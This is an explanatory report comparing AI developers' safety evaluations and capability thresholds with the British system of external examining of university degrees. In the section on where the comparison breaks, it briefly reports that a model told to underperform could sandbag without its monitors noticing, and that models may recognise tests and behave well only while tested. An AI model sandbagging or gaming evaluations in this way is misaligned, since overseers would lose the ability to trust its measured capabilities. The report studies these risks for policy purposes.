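# Keeping AI Safety Evaluations Comparable Across Developers and Over Time

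## What a passed safety evaluation means and how universities check each other's marking

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a test of its risks that informs decisions about whether to release it, to whom, and with what protections. The companies that train and release these models, known as developers or labs, run most of the tests themselves and publish the results in a long document called a system card. A model passes when it meets the stated safety requirement. For a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, that means staying below the threshold at which the developer's policy, a standard or a law calls for further safeguards. British universities have had a similar arrangement for almost two centuries. Each awards its own degrees, and academics from other universities check that its marking meets a common standard.

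### Two passes in one week

Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores below the company's "indicative" thresholds on three biology tests. These results differ in four underlying ways, though a reader could easily take them for the same result.

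One difference is the threshold, which Anthropic describes in words and OpenAI sets as numbers on particular tests. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can stand in for the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI set the threshold at a prediction error of 9.40 (lower is better) after consulting an empirical baseline, its own staff and 14 outside experts. Astra scored 13.13. There is no obvious way to convert between OpenAI's number and Anthropic's description, and OpenAI concedes that setting a threshold for this task is difficult.

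Scores also depend on the test protocol, meaning the full set of conditions from the model version to the scoring. Both system cards report a score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory virology that include images. Mythos 5.1 got 0.58 and Astra got 57.8%, but Astra's figure leaves out every question the model refused to answer. A model that refused 20 questions in 100 and got 46 of the other 80 right would score 57.5% by that method and 46% by a plain count. Astra's figure also comes from a pre-release version that still had its training to refuse. Anthropic took several scores in the same group of tests from an earlier "helpful-only" version of its model, one without that training, because refusals were lowering the results. It had also just updated its implementation of the VCT. Under the old implementation, its model Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos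 5 scored 0.56, while under the new one Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic reasonably considers gaps of this size meaningless, so readers can learn very little from a tie between two companies at 58%.

The evaluators also differed. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house and used outside partners for some. Astra's VCT score came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio called the score the highest it had observed, though Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5 was higher.

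The last part is the verdict rule, which turns several results into one decision. Anthropic weighed expert ratings, a team exercise and automated tests together to reach an overall judgement, which it holds "with some uncertainty". It cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. For Mythos 5, the previous model, Anthropic had called the same verdict "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI compared each score with its threshold. If a model exceeded the threshold on virus evolution but planned badly, OpenAI's method would flag it, while Anthropic's might still pass it.

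### Capability, tendency and safeguards

"Safety evaluation" covers tests of three different things, and a good score does not point the same way in all of them.

Capability tests measure the most that a model can do. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, attempts and tuning that evaluators use to draw out a capability. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model 41 known flaws in software that runs code in web pages and credits it for each step towards a working attack. OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw and gave full marks for a flaw if any attempt fully succeeded. Astra scored 100%, though OpenAI suspects that its training data included some of the flaws. A weaker model given one attempt instead of five could look much safer than it is.

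Tests of tendency measure what a model does when it has a choice. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and counted how often Astra's behaviour was flagged for serious misalignment, such as overstepping its authority. Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model. Most of the claims in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) are also comparisons with Sol, such as that Astra is more robust or better aligned. These comparisons help someone choosing between two OpenAI models, but they are almost no help in choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic.

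Safeguard tests measure how well protections hold up against attack. In one OpenAI test, an automated attacker repeatedly tries to persuade the model to give harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt allowed. The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would resist all of 100 attempts only about 37% of the time, yet "the model resisted our attacks" could describe either figure.

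A low score is reassuring on a test of dangerous capability, while a high score is reassuring on tests of tendencies and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical process that assesses capabilities first and mitigations second. Crossing a capability threshold does not usually stop a release. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold in its policy for cyberattack capability, and released it with stronger protections. A pass does not always lead to lighter protections either. Anthropic kept its expanded biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1 although it had found the model below CB-2.

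### Three kinds of comparability

People who ask for comparable safety evaluations may want any of three things.

Safety evaluations are comparable between developers when a pass at one company requires the same as a pass at another. The evaluations in the two September system cards are not comparable in this sense, for the reasons above.

Evaluations are comparable between evaluators when two competent evaluators with the same model and evidence would reach the same verdict. Anthropic's expert panel shows how far apart verdicts can be. The company asked specialists to rate the model's help with a catastrophic scenario on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The panel was small and each reviewer worked through their own scenario, so some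 of the gap may come from the scenarios rather than the judges, but the ratings alone don't show how much.

Evaluation results are comparable between years if a pass requires the same thing each year. Standard drift occurs when the requirement changes but the name stays the same. Some change is unavoidable because tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two of its older cyber tests because recent models had saturated them, and it warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. Thresholds change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous edition.

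A field can have one of these without the others. If a single laboratory tested every developer's models in the same way, comparability between developers would improve, but nobody would learn whether a second laboratory would have agreed. A test left unchanged for ten years would give perfectly comparable scores, but they would have stopped measuring risk long before the end.

### How British universities check each other's marking

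Each British university with the power to award degrees designs its own courses, sets and marks its own examinations, and decides who graduates with what, whereas in many countries a national examination decides who has reached a standard. Most British honours degrees carry a class, from first through upper and lower second to third, and employers treat an upper second from one university as roughly equal to an upper second from another. External examining exists to make that comparison reliable. The Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA) counts it among the main ways self-governing institutions have kept their standards comparable.

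A lecturer marks the work, and colleagues at the same university moderate it by checking the marks and correcting them where needed, often marking some of the work a second time. The university also appoints an external examiner, an experienced academic from another institution, usually for four years. According to QAA's *External Examining*, a guide for universities and examiners, the examiner should see assessments before students do and then read a sample of the marked work that includes every class of mark and the fails. On a course with several hundred students, the sample may be about a tenth of the work.

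External examiners check whether the internal markers applied the university's criteria properly, rather than marking work themselves. They also check whether the results fit national reference points, such as published descriptions of what each class of degree requires. They should not ask to change one student's mark, because that would be unfair to students whose work fell outside the sample. If the marking of a whole module seems too generous, an examiner can recommend scaling everyone's marks down.

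The examination board, a committee of the course's staff, then decides the results. External examiners have traditionally sat on the board, though the board decides as a whole. Afterwards, the external examiners write an annual report that covers, among other things, whether standards are comparable with those at other universities they know. The university designs the report form and may reject the examiners' advice, but it should explain why if it does. An examiner with a serious concern can write in confidence to the head of the university and, if that fails, take the matter to QAA.

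According to QAA's *Fact sheet* (2026), all 67 institutions that answered a 2023 survey used external examiners, and subject specialists attended the boards at 85% of them. But the University of Bristol no longer requires attendance, and Wolverhampton now asks examiners to confirm standards after the board has met. The UK Standing Committee for Quality Assessment, which publishes the principles for external examining, notes that England's regulator imposes no particular requirements on it. Official reviews have argued for decades over whether these arrangements keep degrees comparable.

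### Where the two fields are alike

Universities compete for students and award their own degrees, just as AI developers compete for customers and certify their own models. Both rely on expert judgement for the most important decisions, such as whether an essay shows first-class insight or whether a model could replace a rare specialist. There is no formula for these decisions, and written criteria reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it.

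The reviewers come from a small field in which people know each other. Universities rely on one another's staff, and Stott, in *What external examiners do and why it matters*, describes the network of "general reciprocity" that supports the system. She is not a neutral source, since she is QAA's chief executive and was defending external examining against a minister who had called it "inward-focused". AI evaluation has drawn much the same complaint. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) observed that most experts in the safety of the most advanced models work at the companies that build them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI risk among its main causes.

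Outside review is also largely advisory in both fields. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) pointed out that safety testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation with outside evaluators. English universities similarly keep their external examiners by custom. OpenAI lists three forms of outside work on its models: independent evaluations, probing by subject experts, and reviews of the company's methods. The last is closest to external examining because the reviewer checks somebody else's assessment, whereas an organisation like SecureBio runs its own tests.

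### Where the comparison breaks

Universities benefit from high marks, which please students and help recruitment, while developers benefit from low scores on dangerous capabilities. An external examiner who suspects that a first-class mark was too generous can read the essay and see that it is thin. But a low score on a weapons test may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that nobody tried very hard to get it to, and the transcripts can look the same in both cases. External examiners can also trust students to do their best, whereas safety evaluators have to consider that a model may be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without its monitors noticing, though this is no sign that it does so unprompted.

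An examination is meant to show students' best work, so it does no harm that they know they are being examined. A test of tendency, however, is meant to show how a model behaves when nothing is at stake for it, and a model that recognises the test may behave well only during the test. Models sometimes reason in writing about how they will be graded or monitored, and OpenAI now measures how often they do.

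AI models also change faster than university courses. An external examiner serves for four years and sees a new group of students each year, on courses that change slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5.1 followed twelve weeks later, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after that. A yearly report on the standards applied to Mythos 5 would have appeared after both of its successors.

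Finally, a wrong pass can harm people who had no part in the evaluation. A degree that should have been a lower second misleads an employer and disadvantages other graduates, but it usually does little further harm. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, whose victims would have had no involvement with the model. In Britain, outside bodies already have a somewhat larger role in courses that lead to a regulated profession. Stott notes that professional and regulatory bodies often rely on external examiners' reports when they accredit such courses, and that some appoint the examiners themselves instead of leaving the choice to the university.

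## What external examining achieved and what official reviews found

### From Durham to the mass university

Historians usually trace external examining to the University of Durham, which opened in the 1830s and brought in examiners from Oxford so that people would take its degrees seriously. Other new universities followed. Bloxham and Price, in *External examining: fit for purpose?* (2015), describe the practice as a way for each new university to show that its standards were credible. This was still the aim in 1986, when the universities' representative body issued a code of practice stating that the main purpose of external examining was to ensure that degrees in similar subjects were "comparable in standard in different universities".

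For most of this period few young people went to university. Those who did had similar backgrounds and abilities, and their courses were much alike. Brown argues in *Comparability of degree standards?* that it was then reasonable to expect degrees to match, and that a small number of people could check that they did. The arrangement may never have worked as well as its admirers remember, since complaints about the reliability of university examinations go back at least to 1888, but it had a better chance of working then than later. In 1992 the government allowed the polytechnics, which had taught degree courses under a national council, to become universities in charge of their own standards. By about 2010, when Brown was writing, nearly half of young people went into higher education.

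Universities also split degree courses into modules, which students choose and pass one at a time, and began to assess coursework, portfolios and placements alongside the traditional examination. David Warren Piper studied the effects on examining in a survey published in 1994, which Brown considers the most rigorous of its kind. He found that most degrees combined marks from at least ten examiners, and some from forty. It was rare for anyone inside the university to have an overview of all the work, or for one external examiner to moderate it all. When external examiners intervened, they usually dealt with marginal cases. They seldom adjusted a whole range of marks and hardly ever refused to sign off the results.

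In *External examining is failing to uphold UK standards. Discuss* (Times Higher Education, 2025), Durham professor Thom Brooks recalled that he used to receive bundles of scripts through the post, read all the relevant papers and challenge individual marks. Examiners now see only a sample, because universities took in many more students without paying for more of their examiners' time. Brooks finds that examiners who can only rescale a whole module mostly leave the marks alone.

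Brown says full comparability would require standards to match between the parts of a single degree, between one year and the next, between universities teaching the same subject, and between subjects. He thinks the first two are achievable in theory, but marking varies a good deal within universities, and examiners tend to rely on their memory of last year's standard instead of rereading last year's work. QAA found in 2007 that examiners had few opportunities to compare students' work between universities. Even the 1986 code did not guarantee matching standards between subjects. By 1996 the Higher Education Quality Council, QAA's predecessor, had concluded that the system could "no longer be plausibly described as effective" in calibrating standards across the country.

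### The MPs' inquiry and the universities' reply

In 2009 a committee of MPs asked the vice-chancellors of Oxford and Oxford Brookes, a former polytechnic, whether an upper second in history was worth the same from either university. Rust, a specialist in university assessment, recalls in *Are UK degree standards comparable?* (2014) that the MPs accused both vice-chancellors of obfuscation. Rust thinks the correct answer was "we just don't know."

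The inquiry led to the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Students and universities* (2009). According to Dickinson's *External examiners are in the last chance saloon*, the committee complained that examiners' remits were unclear and varied between universities, that their reports often lacked rigour, that universities often failed to act on their recommendations, and that outsiders could not see how universities chose examiners. The committee wanted QAA to help create a national pool from which universities would have to pick their examiners. It also called for a national remit, better training and publication of every examiner's report without redactions. According to Times Higher Education's *Standards* (2009), the MPs accused QAA of an "unduly limited view" of its role because it declined to judge standards itself, and proposed that the government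 either transform or abolish it.

The government said it was disappointed with the report. After the funding council for English universities had also called for a review, Universities UK and GuildHE, which represent universities and colleges, set up a review group under Janet Finch, the vice-chancellor of Keele. In a discussion paper, *Review of External Examining Arrangements in the UK* (Universities UK, GuildHE and the Quality Assurance Agency, 2010), the group said it did not recognise the MPs' account of current practice. It rejected a national register of examiners with national training and possibly national rates of pay. The group thought such a scheme would take a lot of time and bureaucracy, reduce universities' independence and perhaps undermine peer review, and that the known problems were too small and isolated to justify it. It said that comparable degrees meant degrees that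 were "not equal or identical, but broadly comparable".

In its final report in 2011, Finch's group found that external examining worked well and needed no major overhaul. It recommended common minimum expectations for the role, national criteria for appointing examiners, better induction, a core of standard content in examiners' reports, and student access to those reports. Peter Williams, a former head of QAA, counted this as at least the fourth attempt at reform in 40 years. He approved of its greater realism but saw "no real attempt to get to grips with comparability". He also asked how broad "broad" was meant to be in the phrase the group favoured.

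Universities carried out most of Finch's recommendations after QAA wrote nearly all of them into the national code. In 2015 reviewers checked fifteen of the main recommendations against official reports on 19 universities and colleges and the published policies of 21 more, and found that most were in place. Dickinson later complained that many had not been carried out, but he gave no count, and the reviewers' checks are better evidence. His complaint is much more accurate about the MPs' proposals, since universities still choose their own examiners and nobody has made QAA responsible for keeping standards consistent across institutions.

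Official bodies also claimed less for external examining during these years. Finch's group wanted examiners to compare students' performance only with similar programmes they already knew. QAA added in its new code that examiners were not the "sole guarantors" of comparability. In 2012 the Higher Education Academy, a body that supported university teaching, conceded in a handbook for examiners that the idea of one examiner judging the national standard of a course "has always been flawed". Rust cites this admission with approval, arguing that even the most experienced examiners know only part of the country and have had no chance to calibrate their standards with others in their discipline. A survey for the 2015 review supports his point about examiners' limited experience. Of the 602 examiners who answered, 464 had held five appointments or fewer, at a time when 159 institutions could award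 degrees.

### The 2015 review

The funding council commissioned the next review from the Academy itself. Besides the survey of examiners, the Academy questioned nearly 900 students and senior staff in charge of quality at 98 of the 159 institutions, held meetings around the country and read the research. Higher Education Academy's *A review of external examining arrangements across the UK* (2015) is based on a distinction between "academic standards" and "quality standards", which earlier official reports had often blurred. Academic standards are the levels that students reach. Quality standards concern how well a university runs its assessment, from setting the tasks to conducting the examination board. A department can follow every procedure and still award upper seconds for work that would earn a lower second elsewhere.

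Among those involved in external examining, 88% of examiners and 97% of quality officers thought it could be relied on to assure that standards were right. Only 13% of examiners had felt pressure "not to rock the boat". The Academy nevertheless found "little evidence" that external examiners are an effective safeguard for academic standards. Research showed that examiners applied standards unreliably and interpreted the same written criteria differently. The survey showed that universities tended to pick examiners from institutions like themselves, which made national comparison harder still. And 43% of examiners described their role as largely checking processes, whereas only 13% of quality officers saw it that way. So a fair number of universities may believe their examiners are checking standards when the examiners believe their job is to check procedures.

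The surveys and the research conflict, and the research deserves more weight on this point. The Academy recruited examiners largely through mailing lists, including one devoted to external examining, and acknowledged that people with a special interest may have been more likely to reply. More importantly, examiners who have never marked the same scripts cannot discover whether they disagree, so confidence of 88% would be expected whether or not they agreed with each other.

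The Academy recommended keeping external examiners, with a clearer national remit, proper training and fairer pay. It asked for an appointments process run by the sector, independently of individual universities, and for regular calibration, in which examiners in a discipline would assess the same work and discuss their differences. It also asked for a review of the rules that turn marks into degree classes, which examiners largely do not control.

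Training has advanced the most. A reader commenting on Stott's article wrote that over 4,000 people have taken the national course for examiners, although Brooks finds that examiners rarely take up the training on offer. Examiners are still not appointed independently, and in 2025 Brooks was still proposing a College of External Examiners that would accredit them and allocate them to universities. Calibration has not spread to the whole sector either. QAA reviewed the system again in 2022 and, as Stott reports, found unclear roles, uneven application of standards, poor pay and too little support from examiners' own universities. All of these problems were in the 2015 review. QAA responded with agreed principles, much as Finch's group had done.

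### Six assumptions about examiners

Most official reviewers assumed that examiners know the standard and can apply it. To check whether this is true, Bloxham and Price identified six assumptions on which external examining depends and compared each with the published research.

1. Academics share a consensus on standards that is stable over time and across courses and universities. Bloxham and Price found that markers instead build up personal standards from their own experience, and that studies over several decades show low agreement between them. Much of the standard is also unwritten, so people find it hard to notice when it drifts.

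2. Everyone understands the examiner's role in the same way. An official study in 1996 had already found four versions of it: additional examiner, moderator, calibrator and consultant. Examiners who see themselves as consultants are likelier to look at teaching and procedures than at the level of students' work.

3. Universities have processes that build a consensus which examiners can then apply. The main effort since the 1990s has gone into documents, such as descriptions of each level of qualification and each subject. But committees that seek agreement tend to settle on abstract wording, and people who agree on the words may still mean different things by them. Examiners, in any case, rely more on personal experience than on the national documents.

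4. Examiners have extensive knowledge of standards in their subject across the country. Most have seen only a few institutions. Because a small team often covers a whole degree, some of them also judge work outside their own specialism. When researchers asked academics why they became examiners, nobody mentioned calibrating their own standards.

5. Examiners represent the shared standard reliably and avoid the weaknesses of ordinary markers. Bloxham and Price found little research on examiners themselves, so they argued from studies of other markers, who respond to things like the presentation of an essay or the quality of the other work they have seen. Examiners are less likely to know the student, which may protect them from one source of bias.

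6. Examiners understand how complicated judgement and assessment are. A survey in 1989 found that they drew on their experience and knowledge of their subject, and very little on research into examining.

Bloxham and Price conclude that these assumptions are, "if not disproven, certainly lacking in sound supporting evidence". All six are weak, but some fail more clearly than others. The assumption of a common role is false, as the gap between 43% and 13% in the Academy's survey confirmed. So is the assumption that examiners know the whole country's standards, as their short lists of appointments show. The assumptions that a stable consensus exists and that documents can create one fail for fine distinctions, such as the line between an upper and a lower second. They hold up somewhat better in general terms, since markers largely agree about the qualities they are looking for.

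Bloxham and Price could only infer external examiners' reliability from evidence about other markers, but the Academy cited two studies that tested external examiners directly and found their judgements inconsistent. The evidence on examiners' understanding of assessment is the weakest of the six. Much of it is old, and far more academics now receive training in teaching, though a 2014 study of examiners' reports still found that their understanding varied. The Academy's review is not wholly independent confirmation of Bloxham and Price, because it cites their article and covers much of the same research.

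Bloxham and Price did not want to abolish external examining either. If standards exist only in the shared practice of markers, academics need occasions to look at each other's marking, and external examining is one of the few they have. They objected to reforms that tightened procedures but left examiners' judgement unchanged.

### What examiners do well

Clare Peddie, a vice-principal at the University of St Andrews, made the practical case for the system in Times Higher Education's debate. External examiners work before results are final, so a university can still correct current students' grades, whereas a regulator that analyses results afterwards can only help later students. The system is also cheap because examiners receive small fees. Peddie roughly estimates that between 10,000 and 15,000 take part each year. St Andrews uses about 130 and responds to some 150 reports a year. Peddie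 admits that examiners sometimes miss mistakes or are too gentle, and gives no figure for the mistakes they catch.

The reviews support much of this. The Academy judged that the system helps keep assessment fair, gives course teams advice and spreads good practice, and few people it consulted disagreed. Stott adds that, in QAA's 2022 review, universities valued examiners for challenging course teams in ways that other procedures did not always do. Most of this evidence is opinion from people who run the system or take part in it. The Academy did not compare courses with and without external examiners, so its review does not show how much worse the marking would be without them.

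Deterrence is even harder to observe. Lecturers who know that an outsider will read their students' scripts have a reason to mark them carefully, and if they do, the outsider will find little to correct. Warren Piper found that examiners seldom change much, but this would be expected whether they deterred careless marking or simply approved whatever they were given. Brown doubts most of the larger claims for external examining but credits it with helping to keep universities "honest". Ron Barnett, in a reader's comment on the Times Higher Education debate, pointed out that Warren Piper judged the system necessary despite its weaknesses.

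Examiners do better on process than on comparability because the criteria and the sample give them nearly everything they need to check whether a department followed its own rules. To judge whether the same essay would have earned the same mark at another university, they would also need that university's marked essays, but they usually rely on memory instead. Outside reviewers whom an AI developer invites to check its methods are in the same position. They can report that the company ran the tests it described and interpreted them sensibly, but not that its pass matches a competitor's unless they have seen how the competitor tests and decides.

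Some defenders reply that universities should not try to match each other. Peter Main, an emeritus professor of physics at King's College London, argues that different universities teach different students for different careers, and that a universal standard would destroy this variety. He would have examiners enforce a minimum standard, as accrediting bodies already do in medicine and engineering, and check that each course does what it claims. Brown takes a similar view. The Academy's respondents thought comparability was stronger at the minimum level and in subjects that a professional body regulates.

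A minimum standard is a more modest goal, but the Academy noted that once universities agree on a passing threshold, they have committed themselves to some comparability across the country, so someone has to be able to judge it. The argument from variety is also much weaker for AI. Two universities may have good reasons to teach history differently, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whichever company trained it.

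### The 2025 white paper and its sequel

The UK government reopened the question in October 2025. Its *Post 16 Education and Skills white paper* announced that it would work with the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, to assess "the merits of the sector continuing to use the external examining system" to ensure rigorous standards. Ministers were worried about rising grades and wanted to know how far falling standards explained the rise.

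Many academics thought ministers had picked the wrong target. Stott pointed to the 2022 review, in which only a third of external examiners said universities asked them to comment on the rules for calculating degree classes. Reforming external examining to stop grade inflation, she wrote, would be "like changing the curtains because the roof is leaking". That is a fair defence of the examiners, but it also means that the main outside check on degrees usually leaves out one of the steps that decide them. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, feared that the government would replace expert judgement with a single numerical measure, which could not account for the differences between disciplines.

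According to the Office for Students' *Report from the Quality Assessment Committee* (2026), the regulator's committee discussed external examining in January 2026. Officials told members that universities had made progress on standards, for example by publishing statements about their degree results, but that the substantive concerns of the 2015 review "remain". The regulator withheld the members' own views from publication. The committee's report of its next meeting, in March, does not mention external examining.

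The Office for Students does not appear to have published an assessment of the merits of external examining by the start of December 2026, and English universities still appoint external examiners. In October it consulted on a related reform, a new system for judging the quality of teaching at every registered university and college, described in its *OfS seeks views on how the revised Teaching Excellence Framework would work* (2026). In November it also set out how universities should keep their assessments secure, which in many cases will mean testing students without access to AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026).

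## Writing a standard that every developer can be held to

### What a usable standard contains

British universities tried to make their marking consistent by writing down a shared standard, and AI developers have begun the same way. For two companies to apply a written safety standard the same way, it must state the hazard it guards against, the threshold at which that hazard becomes serious, the evidence that would show a model has crossed the threshold, and the action that follows.

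The biology rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, are a fair example. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only basic scientific training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical weapons, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. The evidence comes largely from four tests of laboratory knowledge. On a set of 322 virology questions, for instance, OpenAI treats a score above 31% as a warning, because only about a fifth of human experts did better. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI has to strengthen its protections against theft and misuse before releasing it.

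Outsiders can't check a company's verdict if it leaves out the evidence, and a company that leaves out the action can announce that a model has crossed a threshold and carry on as before. Anthropic's original policy linked threshold and action closely, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the AI policy institute GovAI. Each capability level had its own required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place before its models reached the next level.

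A standard needs to specify how large a harm must be, as well as what kind. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "catastrophic risk" but uses the term in its plain meaning, without a specific definition. An outside evaluator could decide whether a scenario with 5,000 deaths meets OpenAI's definition, but would have to ask Anthropic whether it counts as catastrophic.

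### How universities wrote their standards down

In January 1994 the education secretary, John Patten, visited Malaysia and Singapore and heard many complaints about what British universities were selling there. Brown recounts that Patten then asked the Higher Education Quality Council to pay more attention to "broad comparability" between institutions. The Council responded mainly by proposing a set of shared documents, which QAA later took over.

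One of them, the national qualifications framework, describes what each level of award requires, so that an honours degree should involve the same level of work in any subject. Subject benchmark statements describe what a graduate in a particular subject should know and be able to do. Visiting academics reviewed how each university used these documents. They published a judgement of "confidence", "limited confidence" or "no confidence", and a university could lose funding over a bad judgement.

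Neither document defined the boundary between an upper and a lower second. In 2019 the UK Standing Committee for Quality Assessment published descriptions of all four honours classes, covering knowledge, thinking and practical skills, as a reference point for the whole country. The descriptions rely heavily on adjectives to separate one class from the next.

The Council had already seen the problem with this approach in 1997. It concluded that assessors judge consistently when they have worked together over time and absorbed the same examples, and that written criteria "cannot substitute for these", however carefully people use them. It warned that assessors at separate sites who rely on documents will draw their boundaries in markedly different places. Until 1992, the national council that awarded the polytechnics' degrees had relied more on people, sending panels of academics, many from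 established universities, to judge whether each proposed course was up to standard.

### Why words do not fix a level

Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of assessment, explained the difficulty in *Specifying and promulgating achievement standards* (1987) and returned to it in *The futility of attempting to codify academic achievement standards* (2014). He uses "criterion" for a quality that markers look for, such as the strength of an argument, and "standard" for a fixed level of that quality. Written descriptions are good at naming criteria, but they set the level with words such as "excellent", "good" and "adequate", which only rank work. Every marker agrees that excellent work is better than good work, but a department with mostly weak students and one with mostly strong students can draw the line between the two in quite different places.

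Defining a standard in more detail doesn't help much. A university that defines "excellent" as "sustained critical insight" then has to say how much insight it means, and the next definition will raise the same question. Sadler concluded that the level has to be set by actual pieces of student work that assessors have examined together and agreed to place there, with their reasons attached. A marker can then compare a new essay with one that only just earned a first. "Excellent" remains a useful label because it now refers to examples that markers can look up.

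One example essay cannot represent all first-class work, because students can reach the same level in very different ways. Markers may also reward other essays for sharing its superficial features. A standard therefore needs several examples, each with an explanation. The most useful are just above and just below the grade boundary, since few markers need help with very strong or very weak work.

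AI companies use similar words in their thresholds, such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "dramatic". Thresholds that use numbers can also be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic described one threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress in capabilities or only doubling researchers' productivity. Five weeks later, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant overall progress, which is much harder to double because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

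### One hazard, three thresholds

AI models now help build their successors. If they become good enough at it, each generation could speed up the development of the next, and dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than developers can test for or guard against them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for this hazard.

Anthropic's threshold is "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The company counts it as met if it observes or expects a doubling and the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The new rate has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about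 five times the cost.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' gains, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. High requires tighter security, while Critical requires OpenAI to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. These thresholds may change, because OpenAI is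 rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI comes close to Sadler's method when it cites the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a new generation, but one example does not show how small a step would still count. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, makes this complaint and adds that the Critical threshold would take effect too late, after about three years' worth of progress.

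The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold without a number. A model reaches the first level when its use in AI development has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A company and an outside evaluator could look at the same 40% speed-up and disagree about whether it was substantial.

### The verdicts of autumn 2026

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its internal index of model capability had risen steadily, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The article also reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of changes.

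Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion on 10 November. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, it said that it had met its threshold, and that it based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement after five tests of research skills such as training small models and making software run faster. In one test, the model had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It found 32 (78.05%). OpenAI described this score as below its indicative threshold but did not state the threshold alongside it, though it does so for its biology tests. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High, while rating the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below that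 level, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

OpenAI also uses other words for similar progress. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had, by its own metrics, achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. So in the same month OpenAI had an automated intern but not yet the equivalent of a mid-career assistant. Both statements can be true, but the terms do not define where one level ends and the other begins.

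### Models or definitions?

Each company has judged only its own models, by its own definition. To tell whether results differ because of the models or the definitions, someone would have to judge all three companies' models by all three definitions. The table shows how much of this the public evidence covers. The dated entries are the companies' own findings, and the others are inferences.

| Company | A mid-career assistant for every researcher (OpenAI's High) | Progress has substantially sped up (Google DeepMind) | Doubling observed or expected (Anthropic) |
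|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably yes | Not claimed | Yes (November) |
| OpenAI | Yes (November) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | Possibly | No significant speed-up (October) | Unknown |

Anthropic would be unlikely to expect AI to double its rate of progress if its models were less useful than a mid-career engineer. Google DeepMind might also reach OpenAI's High threshold, since AI writes most of its code. That would not contradict its own report, because High concerns how much a model helps each researcher, while the other two thresholds concern how fast the models improve.

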